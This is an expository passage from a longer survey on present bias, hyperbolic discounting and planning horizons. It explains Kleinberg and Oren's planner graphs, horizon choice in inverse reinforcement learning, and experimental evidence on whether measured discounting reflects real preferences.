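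Kleinberg and Oren's other main result limits how many different paths naive planners with different degrees of bias take through the same graph. A graph of n points may contain exponentially many paths, but planners use at most about n²/2 of them as β runs from 0 to 1. At any point, the apparent cost of going to a neighbouring point is the cost of the step plus β times the cost of the lowest-cost path from there. This is a straight line when plotted against β. The person chooses the lowest line, and a straight line can be the lowest of several over only a single interval, so each step is chosen over one interval of β. Whenever the path changes as β rises from 0, the first step on the old path that differs from the new one has reached the end of its interval and will never return. The number of paths is therefore limited by the number of links, which is at most about n²/2.

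### What a path reveals about β

When the costs are known, a naive planner's path therefore narrows β only to an interval. Kleinberg and Oren do not use their first example for inference, but it can be used that way. Suppose an observer knows every cost in the table and sees someone take path C. At the start, the person must have preferred the apparent cost of B, 8 + 16β, to that of A, 16 + 4β, so β is below 2/3. After the first step, they preferred 2 + 16β to 8 + 8β, which only requires β to be below 3/4. Nobody in this model completes B, because everyone who sets out to do so switches to C. The observer can therefore conclude from path C that β is below 2/3, and could conclude from path A that it is above 2/3.

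Watching the same person repeat the task doesn't narrow the interval for β, because they take the same path each time, but watching them do a different task can. A person begins the two-step project only if 1 + 4β is at most 7β, which means β is at least 1/3. They then quit only if 4 is more than 7β, which means β is below 4/7. Someone who takes path C and also abandons the project therefore has a β between 0.33 and 0.57.

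More often, the observer wants to find out the costs. Suppose the observer knows every cost except that of the last step of path C, and assumes that the person plans consistently. C must then be the lowest-cost path. Its first two steps together cost 10 and path A costs 20, so the observer concludes that the last step costs less than 10, when it actually costs 16. With the correct β of 1/2, the observer would conclude only that the last step costs less than 20, which is less precise but true.

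### Planners who foresee their bias

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) shows that a sophisticated planner on the same graphs never spends more than 1/β times the minimum effort, however large the graph. The proof works backwards from the goal. Suppose the limit holds from every later point. The planner could then take the first step of the path that needs the least effort, knowing that the rest would take at most 1/β times the minimum from there. Whatever they choose instead has to look at least as good to them, and this keeps the total within the limit.

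Sophistication isn't always an advantage. On some graphs the sophisticated person's total cost is almost 1/β times the naive person's. If the steps bring rewards instead of costs, the comparison reverses, as it did with the film coupon. The naive person always collects at least β times the best possible total, while the sophisticated person may collect an exponentially small share of it.

The limit on costs also depends on whether a person overestimates or underestimates their own bias. Someone who overestimates it, with a β̂ below β, incurs at most 1/β̂ times the minimum cost. Someone who underestimates it even slightly can do as badly as a fully naive person. For example, suppose β = 0.5, β̂ = 0.51, and the cost of a task grows by a factor of 1.99 a day. As with the endless chore, the person waits each day and expects to act the next. After ten days the cost has risen from 1 to 974. With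 an exact belief, the same person would incur a cost of at most 1.99. This is a worst case over all possible graphs. Sarver showed that for any one task with a deadline, a small enough error is still harmless.

Inference is harder with sophisticated planners, because the values of β that fit a path may no longer form a single interval. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' graphs, a person can take two steps that cost 3 and 2, or start with a step that costs 1. After that step, they can either finish right away at a cost of 5 or wait at no cost and finish later at a cost of 49. An unbiased person chooses 3 and 2. A person with β = 1/2 chooses 1 and 5. A person with β = 1/10 would put off the step that costs 5 and later face the one that costs 49. They foresee this, so they choose 3 and 2 instead. An observer who sees someone choose 3 and 2 therefore can't tell whether that person has no present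 bias or a great deal of it.

Raising a reward can make a sophisticated person refuse a task they would have accepted for less. Suppose β = 1/2 and the first step of a task takes 3 units of effort, after which the person can finish with 3 more or wait without effort and finish with 5. A reward of 9 counts as 4.5 in advance. The person knows they would never finish with 5, so they expect to finish with 3 rather than wait. The total effort counts as 3 + 3/2 = 4.5, which the reward matches, and they go ahead. A reward of 10 counts as 5, which makes finishing late just acceptable. The person would now wait after the first step, since 5/2 is less than 3. At the start, the total effort therefore counts as 3 + 5/2 = 5.5, which is more than the reward, and they refuse the task. At a reward of 11 they accept again. The refusal at 10 follows exactly from the person's values and bias, though an observer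 would probably mistake it for a random error.

### Changing moods, ties and sunk costs

With a fixed β, Akerlof sends the parcel on the first day or the last. Real people often delay for a while and then act. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) accounts for this by drawing a new bias at random for each step. In its example, a student has no bias on a third of days and β = 1/3 on the others, and the effort needed to do the homework doubles every day. The student does it on the first unbiased day, which comes after three days on average. Even so, the expected effort grows exponentially with the time allowed, because the rare long delays make the homework so much harder. For any distribution of biases, the worst graph again resembles Akerlof's, where each day the person can either finish, which takes more effort the later it is, or wait, which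 takes none.

Gravin and colleagues also identify tasks in which the damage is limited. If the remaining work never exceeds what it was at the start, a person spends at most n times the minimum over n days. In marathon training, for example, a lazy runner loses fitness but never falls below their starting level. If no step can ever increase the remaining work, and the person is close enough to unbiased often enough, the ratio of what they spend to the minimum stays below a constant. For example, a skier who can buy skis or keep renting buys on the first clear-headed weekend. With a constant strong bias, the skier might rent all season.

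Ties are another possible source of varied behaviour. *Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021) shows that the way a person chooses between options that look equally good can change the total cost exponentially, and proposes that they choose by tossing a coin. For example, someone with β = 1/2 can write reviews today at a cost of 6, or waste the day at a cost of 3 and write them tomorrow, which looks like 3 + 6/2 = 6. If they toss a coin each day from Monday, with a final deadline on Friday, they finish on Monday with probability 1/2 and on Tuesday with probability 1/4, and have a 1 in 16 chance of lasting until Friday, at a total cost of 18. An observer who sees the reviews finished on Wednesday can't tell from that alone whether the person's bias changed or they were indifferent all along.

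People may also care about what they have already spent. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, model this sunk-cost bias by making the reward appear larger by some fraction of past spending. In their example, a yoga class takes 10 units of effort and brings a reward of 19. A basic gym membership costs 1, plus a fee of 2 at the class. A deluxe membership costs 4 and makes the class free. Including effort, the total is 13 with basic and 14 with deluxe. Let β and the sunk-cost fraction both be 1/2.

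A person who foresees neither bias buys the basic membership and never goes. A sophisticated person with present bias alone buys nothing, since they know they wouldn't attend. A person who has and foresees both biases buys the deluxe membership. Having spent 4, they will see the reward as 19 + 2 = 21, which counts as 10.5 and is just enough to get them to a class that takes 10. The basic membership would raise the reward only to 19.5, which counts as 9.75, and the class would then take 12. As in the earlier gym example, an observer who assumes consistent planning has to infer a liking for the membership itself.

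Present bias and sunk-cost bias don't always offset each other. In a four-week class with three projects, a sophisticated person with present bias alone spreads the projects out, because they know that they would drop out if they left two for the last week. If they also have sunk-cost bias, they know that they would let the work pile up and still finish it, with too much effort, so they decide not to enrol. This planner is also hard to simulate, because what they do at each stage depends on all the effort they have already put in. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that predicting their path is NP-hard, meaning that no method is fast on every graph unless a widely held conjecture is false. If the effort for each task is a whole number and the total is modest, the calculation is manageable.

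### Redesigning the task

The deadline in the three-week course worked by deleting an option, but deleting every option except the path a person should follow can fail for naive planners. The example below has the same structure as one by Kleinberg and Oren, who compare theirs to learning the violin. Beginning takes 5 units of effort. The pupil can then practise seriously, which takes 16 units immediately, or casually, which takes 7 immediately and 12 later. Either way the reward is 28, which counts as 14 when β = 1/2.

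At the start, the serious plan looks like 5 + 16/2 = 13 and the casual one like 5 + 19/2 = 14.5, so only the serious plan seems worthwhile, and the pupil begins. Serious practice then counts at its full 16, which is too much. Casual practice looks like 7 + 12/2 = 13, so the pupil switches to it and later completes the remaining 12 as well. The pupil would never have begun without the serious option and would have quit without the casual one. An observer who modelled only the options that people actually take would therefore predict the wrong behaviour.

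Tang and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find a set of deletions that gets a naive person to the goal, and also to find the smallest total of rewards to place along the way. Albers and Kraft independently proved the first result. They also found that if a designer can make steps harder as well as delete them, a fast method can get the person to the goal with at most twice the smallest possible reward. The deletion problem is easy for sophisticated planners. They make no false plans, so they have no use for a path they won't take. Leaving a single path is therefore always enough, and Kleinberg and colleagues give a fast way to find it. Promised rewards raise a further problem with naive people, because a designer can motivate them with a bonus on a step they will plan to take but never reach.

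Dividing a task into smaller steps also helps people finish it. Suppose a task costs 75 and brings a reward of 100, and β is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the population. If the task is not divided, only people with a β of at least 0.75 do it, a quarter of the total. If it is split into a step of 25 and then one of 50, everyone with a β of at least 0.5 starts and finishes it. Kleinberg and Oren show that the best division into k steps raises the share who finish from 1 − c/r to (1 − c/r)^(1/k), where c is the cost and r the reward. In this example, four steps raise the share to 71%. The formula assumes that dividing the work adds no cost.

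### What the model leaves out

The results are theorems about how large a loss can be in possible tasks, and they give little information about how large it usually is. The basic model has no chance events and no learning, and every cost is known in advance. It also has no random mistakes, so a single step that doesn't fit would rule out every value of β. An observer could fix this by applying Boltzmann choice to the apparent costs, as Skalse and Abate do with their planners. Each path would then make some values of β more probable without ruling out the rest.

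A harder problem for inference is that the observer has to know the graph as the person sees it. The violin pupil's behaviour depends on a path they never take, and a pupil with the same values who had never thought of practising seriously would behave differently. The model also assumes that everyone sees the whole graph perfectly. The student in the three-week course puts too little weight on the last week but sees it clearly from the first. Someone with no present bias who didn't look that far ahead could also leave both projects until the end.

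## Short planning horizons

Suppose the student in the three-week course has no present bias but thinks about only one week at a time. In each of the first two weeks, doing nothing takes 1 unit of effort and starting a project takes 4, so this student does nothing. In the last week, the student takes the pass into account. It is worth 16 and the two projects take 9 units of effort, so the student does them, for a total effort of 11 when 9 would have been enough. An observer can't tell this student from the present-biased one until that week, when the present-biased student, who counts the pass as worth only 8, drops out.

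### Three kinds of short-sightedness

The word "myopia" can mean a low but constant discount factor, present bias, or planning only a fixed number of steps ahead. A constant discount factor does not cause people to change their minds, however low it is, while present bias causes them to switch to a smaller, earlier reward as it gets close.

Skalse and Abate treat a short planning horizon as another discount function, which they call bounded planning. It gives full weight to rewards up to n steps away and none to later ones. This isn't exponential discounting (except when n = 0, which is the same as γ = 0), so it also causes changes of mind, but these can be toward the larger, later reward. Suppose someone who looks 30 days ahead can have $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31. Today they consider only the $100, so they plan to take it. Tomorrow they will consider both and prefer the $110.

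The reversal happens because the horizon moves forward every day. A tenant who ignores everything after the lease ends has a fixed horizon, so the passing of time gives them no reason to change a plan.

### One choice with three explanations

Suppose a person can have a reward of 3 at step 1, their next step, or 10 at step 4. A planner who looks only two steps ahead takes the 3 because they don't consider step 4. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.66 also takes the 3, because 10 × 0.66³ = 2.9. So does a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.29 and δ = 1. In all three cases, an analyst who assumes full planning without discounting concludes that the later outcome is worth less than 3 to the person.

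Changing the offer separates them.

| Offer | Looks two steps ahead | γ = 0.66 | β = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at step 1 or 10 at step 4 | Takes the 3 | Takes the 3 | Takes the 3 |
| 3 at step 1 or 100 at step 4 | Takes the 3 | Waits | Waits |
| 3 at step 1 or 10 at step 3 | Takes the 3 | Waits | Takes the 3 |
| 3 at step 1 or 10 at step 2 | Waits | Waits | Takes the 3 |
| 3 at step 11 or 10 at step 14, decided now | Indifferent | Takes the 3 | Waits |

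A large enough later reward would change either discounter's choice, but no reward at step 4 would change the short-horizon planner's. The analyst's error can therefore be larger for the planner. A discounter with γ = 0.66 who takes the 3 could value the later outcome at up to 10.4, about 3.5 times the analyst's limit. A short-horizon planner who takes the 3 could value it at any amount.

These tests work only if the analyst can vary the offers and knows roughly what they are worth to the person. Apparent impatience can also have other explanations, such as noise in how people imagine the future.

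### Long plans seen in short stretches

Assuming too short a horizon causes the opposite error. If someone waits for the 10, an analyst who thinks they look only two steps ahead has to conclude that they value waiting itself at more than 3.

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans discuss this problem in a 2017 blog post, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples is a student who studies every night to do well in a test. An observer who saw three evenings of study but not the test could easily decide that the student enjoys studying. To recognise the plan, the observer would need a long record of one person, but most available data consist of short snapshots of many people. Raters who judge an answer before its consequences appear have a similar problem.

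Steinhardt and Evans also warn that long plans make inference more sensitive to small errors in the planner model. Suppose each evening of study has a utility of −2 for the student, and passing the exam, which takes ten evenings of study, has a utility of 30. The whole plan then has a utility of 10. Now suppose the planner model wrongly includes a 10% chance that the student misses each later evening, after which they would stop studying and fail, and assumes that the student takes this into account. After the first evening, the chance of completing the other nine is 0.9⁹, or 39%. The expected utility is 11.6 from passing and −13.0 from studying, so the model predicts that the student won't start. If the student does start, the analyst has to infer that passing is worth at least 33.6 or that studying is less unpleasant than it really is. The same 10% chance would make little difference in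 a model of a single evening.

### Setting the horizon in advance

Most inference still assumes that people plan with no limit on how far ahead they look. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. The dominant model in both fields is a person who discounts future rewards exponentially and plans over an infinite horizon. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Most trips end within hours, so the assumption probably matters less there than it would for studying or saving.

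A planner model can instead have a short horizon built in, as in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022). The method learns a cost function from records of the states that a demonstrator passed through, using a simulator of the task. At each step, it samples many possible sequences of the next K actions and gives more weight to those with a low cost under its current estimate of the cost function. It then compares the results with the next K steps of the demonstrations, adjusts the estimate, takes one step and repeats.

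Xu and colleagues wanted to make inference feasible in complicated physical tasks. The analyst chooses K, the number of steps to look ahead, and the method doesn't estimate how far ahead the demonstrator looked. In a 1,000-step simulated task with a one-legged hopping robot, the demonstrator scored about 3,220. With K = 5, the method learned quickly but stopped improving at 1,100. With K = 20 it reached 3,072, and with K = 100 it reached 3,083 but needed more than ten times as much simulation. A horizon of 20 steps was nearly enough for this task. The low score at K = 5 doesn't show how wrong the inferred costs were, because the policy that earned it also looked only five steps ahead. The demonstrators were trained programs, so the results don't show how far ahead people plan.

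### Choosing the horizon that predicts best

An analyst could instead try several horizons and keep the one that best predicts new choices. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) does this with discount factors, which it treats as interchangeable with horizons. For each of 20 candidate discount factors, the method infers a reward function from 80% of the observed choices. It then keeps the discount factor whose policy makes the fewest errors on the other 20%.

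They tested this on four kinds of simulated grid world, with a demonstrator whose true γ was 0.99. The best γ for inference was below 0.99 in every task and with every amount of data, because a lower γ reduces overfitting. If we fix which action gives the highest immediate reward in each state, a person with γ = 0 has only one possible policy, but a very patient person could have many, depending on what comes later. With ten states and four actions, there can be at least 196,830. A model with that much freedom can fit a small sample of choices in many ways, most of them wrong in other states. A lower γ reduces this freedom but misrepresents how the demonstrator plans.

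The γ that predicts best is therefore not an estimate of the person's patience. In these experiments, it first fell and then rose as the amount of data grew, although the demonstrator was the same very patient planner throughout. An analyst who took it as a measure of patience would have wrongly concluded that the demonstrator was short-sighted.

### Comparing people who want the same things

More data from the same person in the same situation doesn't solve the problem, because a different reward function can compensate exactly for a wrong discount factor. Let r(s) be the true reward for reaching state s, and V(s) the value that a person with discount factor γ places on everything after it. An analyst who assumes γ′ can fit the same choices with

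r′(s) = r(s) + (γ − γ′)V(s)

because r′ + γ′V equals r + γV. In the earlier example, the person with γ = 0.66 who turns down the 10 looks exactly like someone who doesn't discount but dislikes waiting. The three steps of waiting would cost this second person 1.5, 2.2 and 3.4, which leaves 2.9 of the 10.

This formula appears in a proof in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The paper's solution is to observe several people who share a reward function but have different discount factors. Each extra person adds an equation for every action in every state, but only one unknown value per state. With enough people, wrong discount factors make the equations contradict each other.

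In one problem simulated by Yao and colleagues, a planner can get a reward of 10 almost at once, or take a less certain route to it that brings 6 or 7 on the way. Planners with a discount factor (γ) below 0.43 go straight for the 10, those between 0.43 and 0.88 try for the 6 first, and those above 0.88 try for the 7. The researchers checked discount factors at intervals of 0.01. With two planners, every pair of different values was compatible with some reward function. Policies based on about 40% of these functions lost more than half of the achievable value in new versions of the task. With three planners, only the true discount factors were compatible with any reward function.

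Their algorithms guess a set of discount factors, look for a reward function that fits, and use the result to improve the guess. The estimates were less exact than the theory allows, partly because the version for noisy planners requires only an approximate match to the observed behaviour. In the problem above, that version estimated discount factors of 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98 when the true ones were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. It ranked the planners correctly but greatly overestimated the patience of the least patient one. In new versions of the task, its reward function lost 21% of the achievable value on average, compared with 4% or less in the two other problems.

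The method makes the strong assumption that everyone shares the same reward function. If one person takes a nearby reward because they like it more than others do, the method will attribute the difference to impatience. The planners were also all simulated exponential discounters, so the results don't show whether the method could identify someone who plans only two steps ahead.

### Changing a person's patience

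*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop et al., 2024) considers tasks such as physiotherapy, where the effort comes long before the benefit. An AI coach observes the person's progress and whether they do each session, and has to infer their discount factor γ and rewards from tens to hundreds of interactions. It can also intervene and see how the person responds. It can temporarily raise γ, for instance by asking the person to imagine a future event as if it were happening now, or make the session less of a burden.

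The coach models the person as moving along a chain of stages towards a goal. If every session is certain to bring progress, the value of continuing with m sessions left is

gγ^m − b(1 − γ^m)/(1 − γ)

where g is the value of the goal and b the burden of a session. Suppose g = 30, b = 2, γ = 0.5 and quitting is worth 0. Continuing is worth 0.25 with three sessions left and −1.9 with four, so the person quits if four or more remain. If the coach raises γ to 0.66 when four remain, continuing is worth 0.9 and the person does the session. After that they finish without help.

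A person with γ = 0.66 and b = 3 would also continue with three sessions left and quit with four, so the coach can't tell from this behavior whether someone is impatient or finds the exercises unpleasant. An intervention that raises γ by 0.16 when five sessions remain can distinguish the two, because the second person would then continue and the first would still quit.

Nofshin and colleagues count two models of a person as equivalent if both lead to the same best interventions, so the coach can make some errors about γ and still choose the best interventions. Finding these interventions is a more modest aim than learning what the person values. They tested the approach on more complex simulated people, not on patients, and they leave hyperbolic discounting to later work.

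## Whether measured hyperbolic discounting is a preference

The planner models described so far mostly treat discounting as reflecting how much a person cares about the future. But someone may also take an early reward because they doubt the later one will arrive, or because they misjudge what it is worth. Most of the evidence that discounting is hyperbolic comes from choices between sums of money, which do not show directly which of these reasons a person had.

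### Choosing between money now and money later

In the standard task, a person chooses between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Researchers often use a list in which the later option stays the same, such as $50 in a year, while the sum available today falls from row to row. Someone who switches at $25 appears to value $50 in a year at $25 today, a loss of 50% a year. If the same person values $50 in a month at $40 today, the loss is 20% in one month, which compounds to 93% a year. The yearly rate of loss falls as the delay grows, which is the hyperbolic pattern.

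One objection to treating measured discounting as a preference is that people can save and borrow. In Thaler's survey, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month to give up $15 now. A respondent with a credit card charging 20% a year could have accepted much less, however impatient they were, because borrowing $15 for a month would cost them only 25 cents. If everyone reasoned this way, the task would measure the interest rates people face rather than their preferences. Most people evidently don't, since the median answer implies a rate of 345% a year and few can have faced interest that high.

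People may also discount a delay more when it is split into shorter intervals, which Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, calls subadditive discounting. Suppose someone discounts any half-year by 20% but a whole year by only 28%. Discounting the two half-years separately would give 36%, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A researcher who compares six months from today with twelve months from today will find declining impatience, since the discount is 20% for the first six months but averages about 15% per half-year over the full year. Yet this person treats the second half-year like the first, and so has no reason to change a plan as it approaches. A hyperbolic discounter would discount the first half-year more than the second, and multiplying the fractions of value left after each half-year would give the fraction left after the whole year.

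Read found strong subadditivity in three experiments and no evidence of declining impatience. In *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, Read and Roelofsma (2003) repeated the test using matching, in which people name the sum that would make two options equal. They again found strong subadditivity, along with weak evidence that patience increased. They question whether hyperbolic discounting adds anything to the explanation.

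### A constant risk of unknown size

Promised money sometimes fails to arrive. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this risk alone can produce a hyperbolic curve when the person is unsure how large the risk is. If a reward has a known, constant risk λ per day of disappearing, it survives for t days with probability e^(−λt), so a person who cares only about the expected amount will discount exponentially.

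Now suppose the person knows that the risk is constant but not how large it is. Their prior for λ is exponential with mean k, so that λ has density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Averaging the chance of survival over all possible risks gives

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic weight. The curve flattens because a reward that has lasted a long time was probably never at much risk. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that the derivation does not refer to a dislike of waiting.

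However, this person doesn't change their mind. In the earlier choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, with k = 0.2, the person plans today to wait for the $110. If both offers still stand on day 30, the expected risk falls by Bayes' rule from 0.2 to 0.2/7, or about 0.03 a day. The $110 then has a 97% chance of still being available a day later and is worth $106.9, so the person waits as planned. A hyperbolic discounter with the same curve would take the $100 on day 30.

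Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, raise this objection to Sozou's model. They give the example of people who plan in February to do their tax return on April 1 but, when the time comes, postpone it to April 15, although it will take longer then. They think Sozou's person should instead become more determined to keep to the plan. With the updating described above, however, the ranking stays the same, because each day that both rewards survive raises their values by the same factor.

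Their own explanation is that rewards sometimes arrive early. Suppose a blackbird can watch only one bush. Raspberries worth 100 calories are due to ripen on day 10, and blackberries worth 125 on day 20. Each fruit has a 4% chance of ripening on any given day before its due date, and crows strip a bush at a rate of 5% a day. At the start, the raspberries are worth 68 calories to the bird and the blackberries 72, largely because the blackberries will probably ripen early. Just before day 10, if nothing has ripened and the crows have stayed away, the raspberries are worth almost 100 and the blackberries 91, so the bird does well to switch to the raspberries.

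An observer would be wrong to call this a lapse of self-control. But Dasgupta and Maskin also suggest that evolution has given animals and people urges that suit typical situations like this one. The same urges can lead them to choose badly when the date of a reward is certain, as it is supposed to be in an experiment. On this account, people really do feel an urge to take the earlier reward, and they may have good reason to resist it.

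Doubt about payment affects answers in the money task. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, a review, describes a study in which people discounted more steeply when the promise came from a fictional character they considered untrustworthy. But doubt probably doesn't explain the whole curve. If it did, a person with k = 0.2 would have to think that a payment due in thirty days had only a 14% chance of arriving.

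### A blurred view of the future

A perfectly patient person can also produce the hyperbolic curve. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) assume that people give every date equal weight but can't tell exactly how good a future reward will be. When they imagine a reward of true value u that is t steps away, their estimate is u plus noise with variance σ²t, which grows with the delay. They also know from experience that such rewards average 0 in value, with variance v.

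Bayes' rule weights each piece of information by the inverse of its variance. The weight on the imagined value is therefore

(1/σ²t) / (1/σ²t + 1/v) = 1/(1 + αt), with α = σ²/v

The rest of the weight goes to the average of 0. Since the noise cancels out over many people, they value the reward at u/(1 + αt) on average, just as hyperbolic discounters would. (This α is unrelated to the one in Boltzmann choice. A higher α here means more noise, while a higher α in Boltzmann choice means less.)

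The two explanations predict different valuations if such rewards are worth something other than 0 on average. If the average is 1 and α = 0.1, a reward of 3 that is ten steps away looks like 2, as if the person discounted it. But a reward of 0.5 at the same distance looks like 0.75, because the person's estimate moves up towards the average. An impatient person would never value a small reward more because it was further away.

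Gabaix and Laibson compare this person to a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting it would do 4 units of harm and swerving would do 2, but potholes usually do about 1. If the noise has nine times the variance of the harm from potholes, the average driver estimates the harm at 1 + (4 − 1)/10 = 1.3 and drives on. An observer who assumed the driver could see the hole clearly would conclude that the driver hardly minded the damage.

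As a reward gets closer, the person sees it more clearly, so they can change their mind just as a hyperbolic discounter does. But they don't want to commit themselves, because a binding choice made in advance would only prevent them from using better information later. Gabaix and Laibson think this may explain why markets offer so few pure commitment products, and why people in most experiments pay little or nothing for them.

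They also cite evidence that patience depends on how well the chooser understands the choice. Monkeys appeared to discount by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but discounted very little when the same delays were part of a foraging task. In another experiment, people who had an hour to think before dividing unpleasant work between that day and a later one chose more patiently than people who decided immediately. These findings fit the model, but they don't show that the noise grows in proportion to the delay, which the exact hyperbolic formula requires.

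### The same curve without any delay

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, removed the delay from the task but kept the arithmetic. Subjects valued $50 "shrunk" by 4% twelve times, with any payment made immediately, instead of $50 in twelve months. The correct answer is 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64, however much a person prefers early rewards. Each of the 500 subjects did 18 of these tasks and the same 18 with real delays in place of the shrinking steps.

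Subjects undervalued payments that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times. Such errors look like hyperbolic discounting. If someone thinks that one step leaves 90% of the money and twelve steps leave 70%, they seem to discount by 10% a step in the first case and by 3% a step in the second. With delays, the implied yearly impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. Without delays, it fell by 4.8 points for each extra twelve steps, or 86% as much.

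People who gave higher values in one version also tended to give higher values in the other, which suggests that the similar averages have a common cause. The correlation was 0.34 after allowing for the differences between tasks. Because taste plays no part in valuing a shrunken payment, Enke and colleagues attribute the correlation to errors that people make in both versions.

In a second experiment, 645 people valued delayed payments, reported how sure they were of each valuation and answered two of the lists twice. The two answers differed on 60% of the repeated lists. Among decisions where the person was certain and consistent, impatience declined only 10% as much as among the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors explain at least 90% of the decline. That figure is based on a correlation, and people who feel sure of their choices could also have different tastes. But uncertainty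 predicted the pattern even among decisions by the same person, which differences in taste between people can't explain.

A third experiment made the task harder by showing some subjects the sums of money as arithmetic expressions, showing others the delays that way, and giving everyone 25 seconds to answer. Their choices became more hyperbolic. The design doesn't separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of the time limit, but neither should have changed how much people cared about the future.

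These errors strongly affect estimates of present bias. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β and δ model to the tasks without delay, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 per step, along with a β of 0.85. This β can only reflect mistakes, though most researchers would take it as clear evidence of present bias.

Another test for present bias is to postpone both payments by the same amount. The interval between them stays the same, so a general difficulty with long intervals should not affect the result. When Enke and colleagues postponed both payments by four or six months, implied yearly impatience fell by about 4 points, as present bias predicts. In the tasks without delay, the equivalent change raised it by about 4 points. The fall was no larger among people who were unsure of their answers, so Enke and colleagues accept it as a sign of real present bias, though a much weaker bias than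 the shape of the curve suggests.

The choices about delayed money were hypothetical, which allowed delays of up to seven years. The main results held in a version with real food delivery vouchers and delays of up to a year. The journal version of *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) restricts the hypothesis to discount rates "over money". The errors may well extend to food, work or health, but the experiments don't test that.

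People who doubt their own answers also seem more willing to change them. Enke and Graeber (2021) found that those who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Someone with a settled preference for getting money sooner would have less reason to follow that advice.

### Asking again four weeks later

Even when both payments are postponed, people make their choices on a single day, whereas time inconsistency is a disagreement between choices made on different days. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that researchers often conflate.

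- Stationarity: on any one day, the choice depends on the two amounts and the time between them, and stays the same if both dates move back equally.
- Time invariance: the person makes the same choice whenever someone offers them the same amounts at the same delays, whatever the calendar date.
- Time consistency: the person ranks two dated payments the same way whenever they are asked.

Any two of these properties imply the third. A study that measures people's preferences only once can test stationarity, but it can't test consistency without assuming time invariance. That assumption fails for Sozou's person. They discount hyperbolically today, so their preferences aren't stationary, but they keep to their plans because by day 30 they have learned that the risk is low.

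Halevy therefore asked economics students in Vancouver three questions. On the first day, he asked how much they would need a week later to give up $100 that day, and how much they would need in week 5 to give up $100 in week 4. Four weeks later, he asked how much they would need the following week to give up $100 immediately. Students could easily collect later payments because they had regular classes. The amounts in this table are examples, but the shares come from the 117 students in the main experiment.

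| Pattern | Today or next week | Week 4 or 5, asked today | Week 4 or 5, asked in week 4 | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three properties hold | $103 | $103 | $103 | 35% |
| Only time invariance holds | $106 | $102 | $106 | 10% |
| Only stationarity holds | $102 | $102 | $106 | 21% |
| Only time consistency holds | $106 | $102 | $102 | 13% |
| None of them holds | $104 | $102 | $106 | 21% |

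The β and δ model with a fixed β predicts the pattern in the second row. Of the 12 students with that pattern, only 3 were more impatient about immediate money, and the other 9 were less impatient about it. In total, 48% of the students were time consistent, or 60% if differences of $1 are ignored. A test on the first day alone would have misjudged 40 of the 117 students, who either seemed inconsistent but later kept to their choice or seemed consistent but later changed it.

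Of the 61 students who changed their answer, 37 (61%) became more impatient when the money was immediate, a share not significantly different from half. Many of these changes may have been noise, especially as most repeated answers in Enke and colleagues' experiment differed even within one session.

The choices about $10 show a clearer shift. On average, the students wanted $10.59 to wait from week 4 to week 5 when asked in advance, and $10.72 when week 4 arrived, a statistically significant difference. But on the first day they had also wanted $10.59 to wait from that day to the next week. They showed no extra preference for immediate money then, so something else must have changed by week 4.

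A shortage of cash is one possible explanation. Of the 37 students who became more impatient about the $100, 18 were among those who chose the immediate money in every row of at least one list. Strong present bias could also produce such answers, but it should have produced them on both dates. Most of these students were much more impatient on one date than on the other, which suggests a temporary need for money. An observer who fitted a fixed β to their choices would mistake that need for a lasting trait.

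Halevy's second group of 59 students did not know in advance that they would get to choose again, and the results were similar. Both groups made choices only about money, with a wait of one week, so the results may not hold for temptations such as smoking or postponing work.

### Money and effort

Some experiments with money find almost no present bias. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger let people divide a sum between two dates instead of choosing one of them. By Halevy's account, only 17% of their subjects became less impatient when both dates moved further away. In other studies the share was as high as 54%. According to Enke and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer found that experiments in which people divide a sum often give a β of about 1. In Enke and colleagues' own choice lists, β averaged 0.87 for confident decisions and 0.72 for uncertain ones.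 If present bias were a preference, it should not depend so much on the format of the question.

Defenders of present bias reply that money is the wrong thing to measure. A payment today doesn't have to be spent today, but people feel the strain of tedious work while doing it. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Sprenger therefore had people divide work between two dates, first in advance and again when the first date arrived. They compared these choices with similar ones about money. On average, people were consistent about money (a β of 1) but not about work (a β below 1).

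This is the type of evidence that Halevy's definitions require, because it compares a plan with a later decision about the same dates. But Halevy is not convinced that using work instead of money explains the difference in results. People made the advance decisions about work in a laboratory and the later ones online, and the payment rule used probabilities, which are known to affect such choices. In a follow-up study that gave each person only one of the two tasks, the change in plans about work was significant only when postponing the work carried a high rate of interest.

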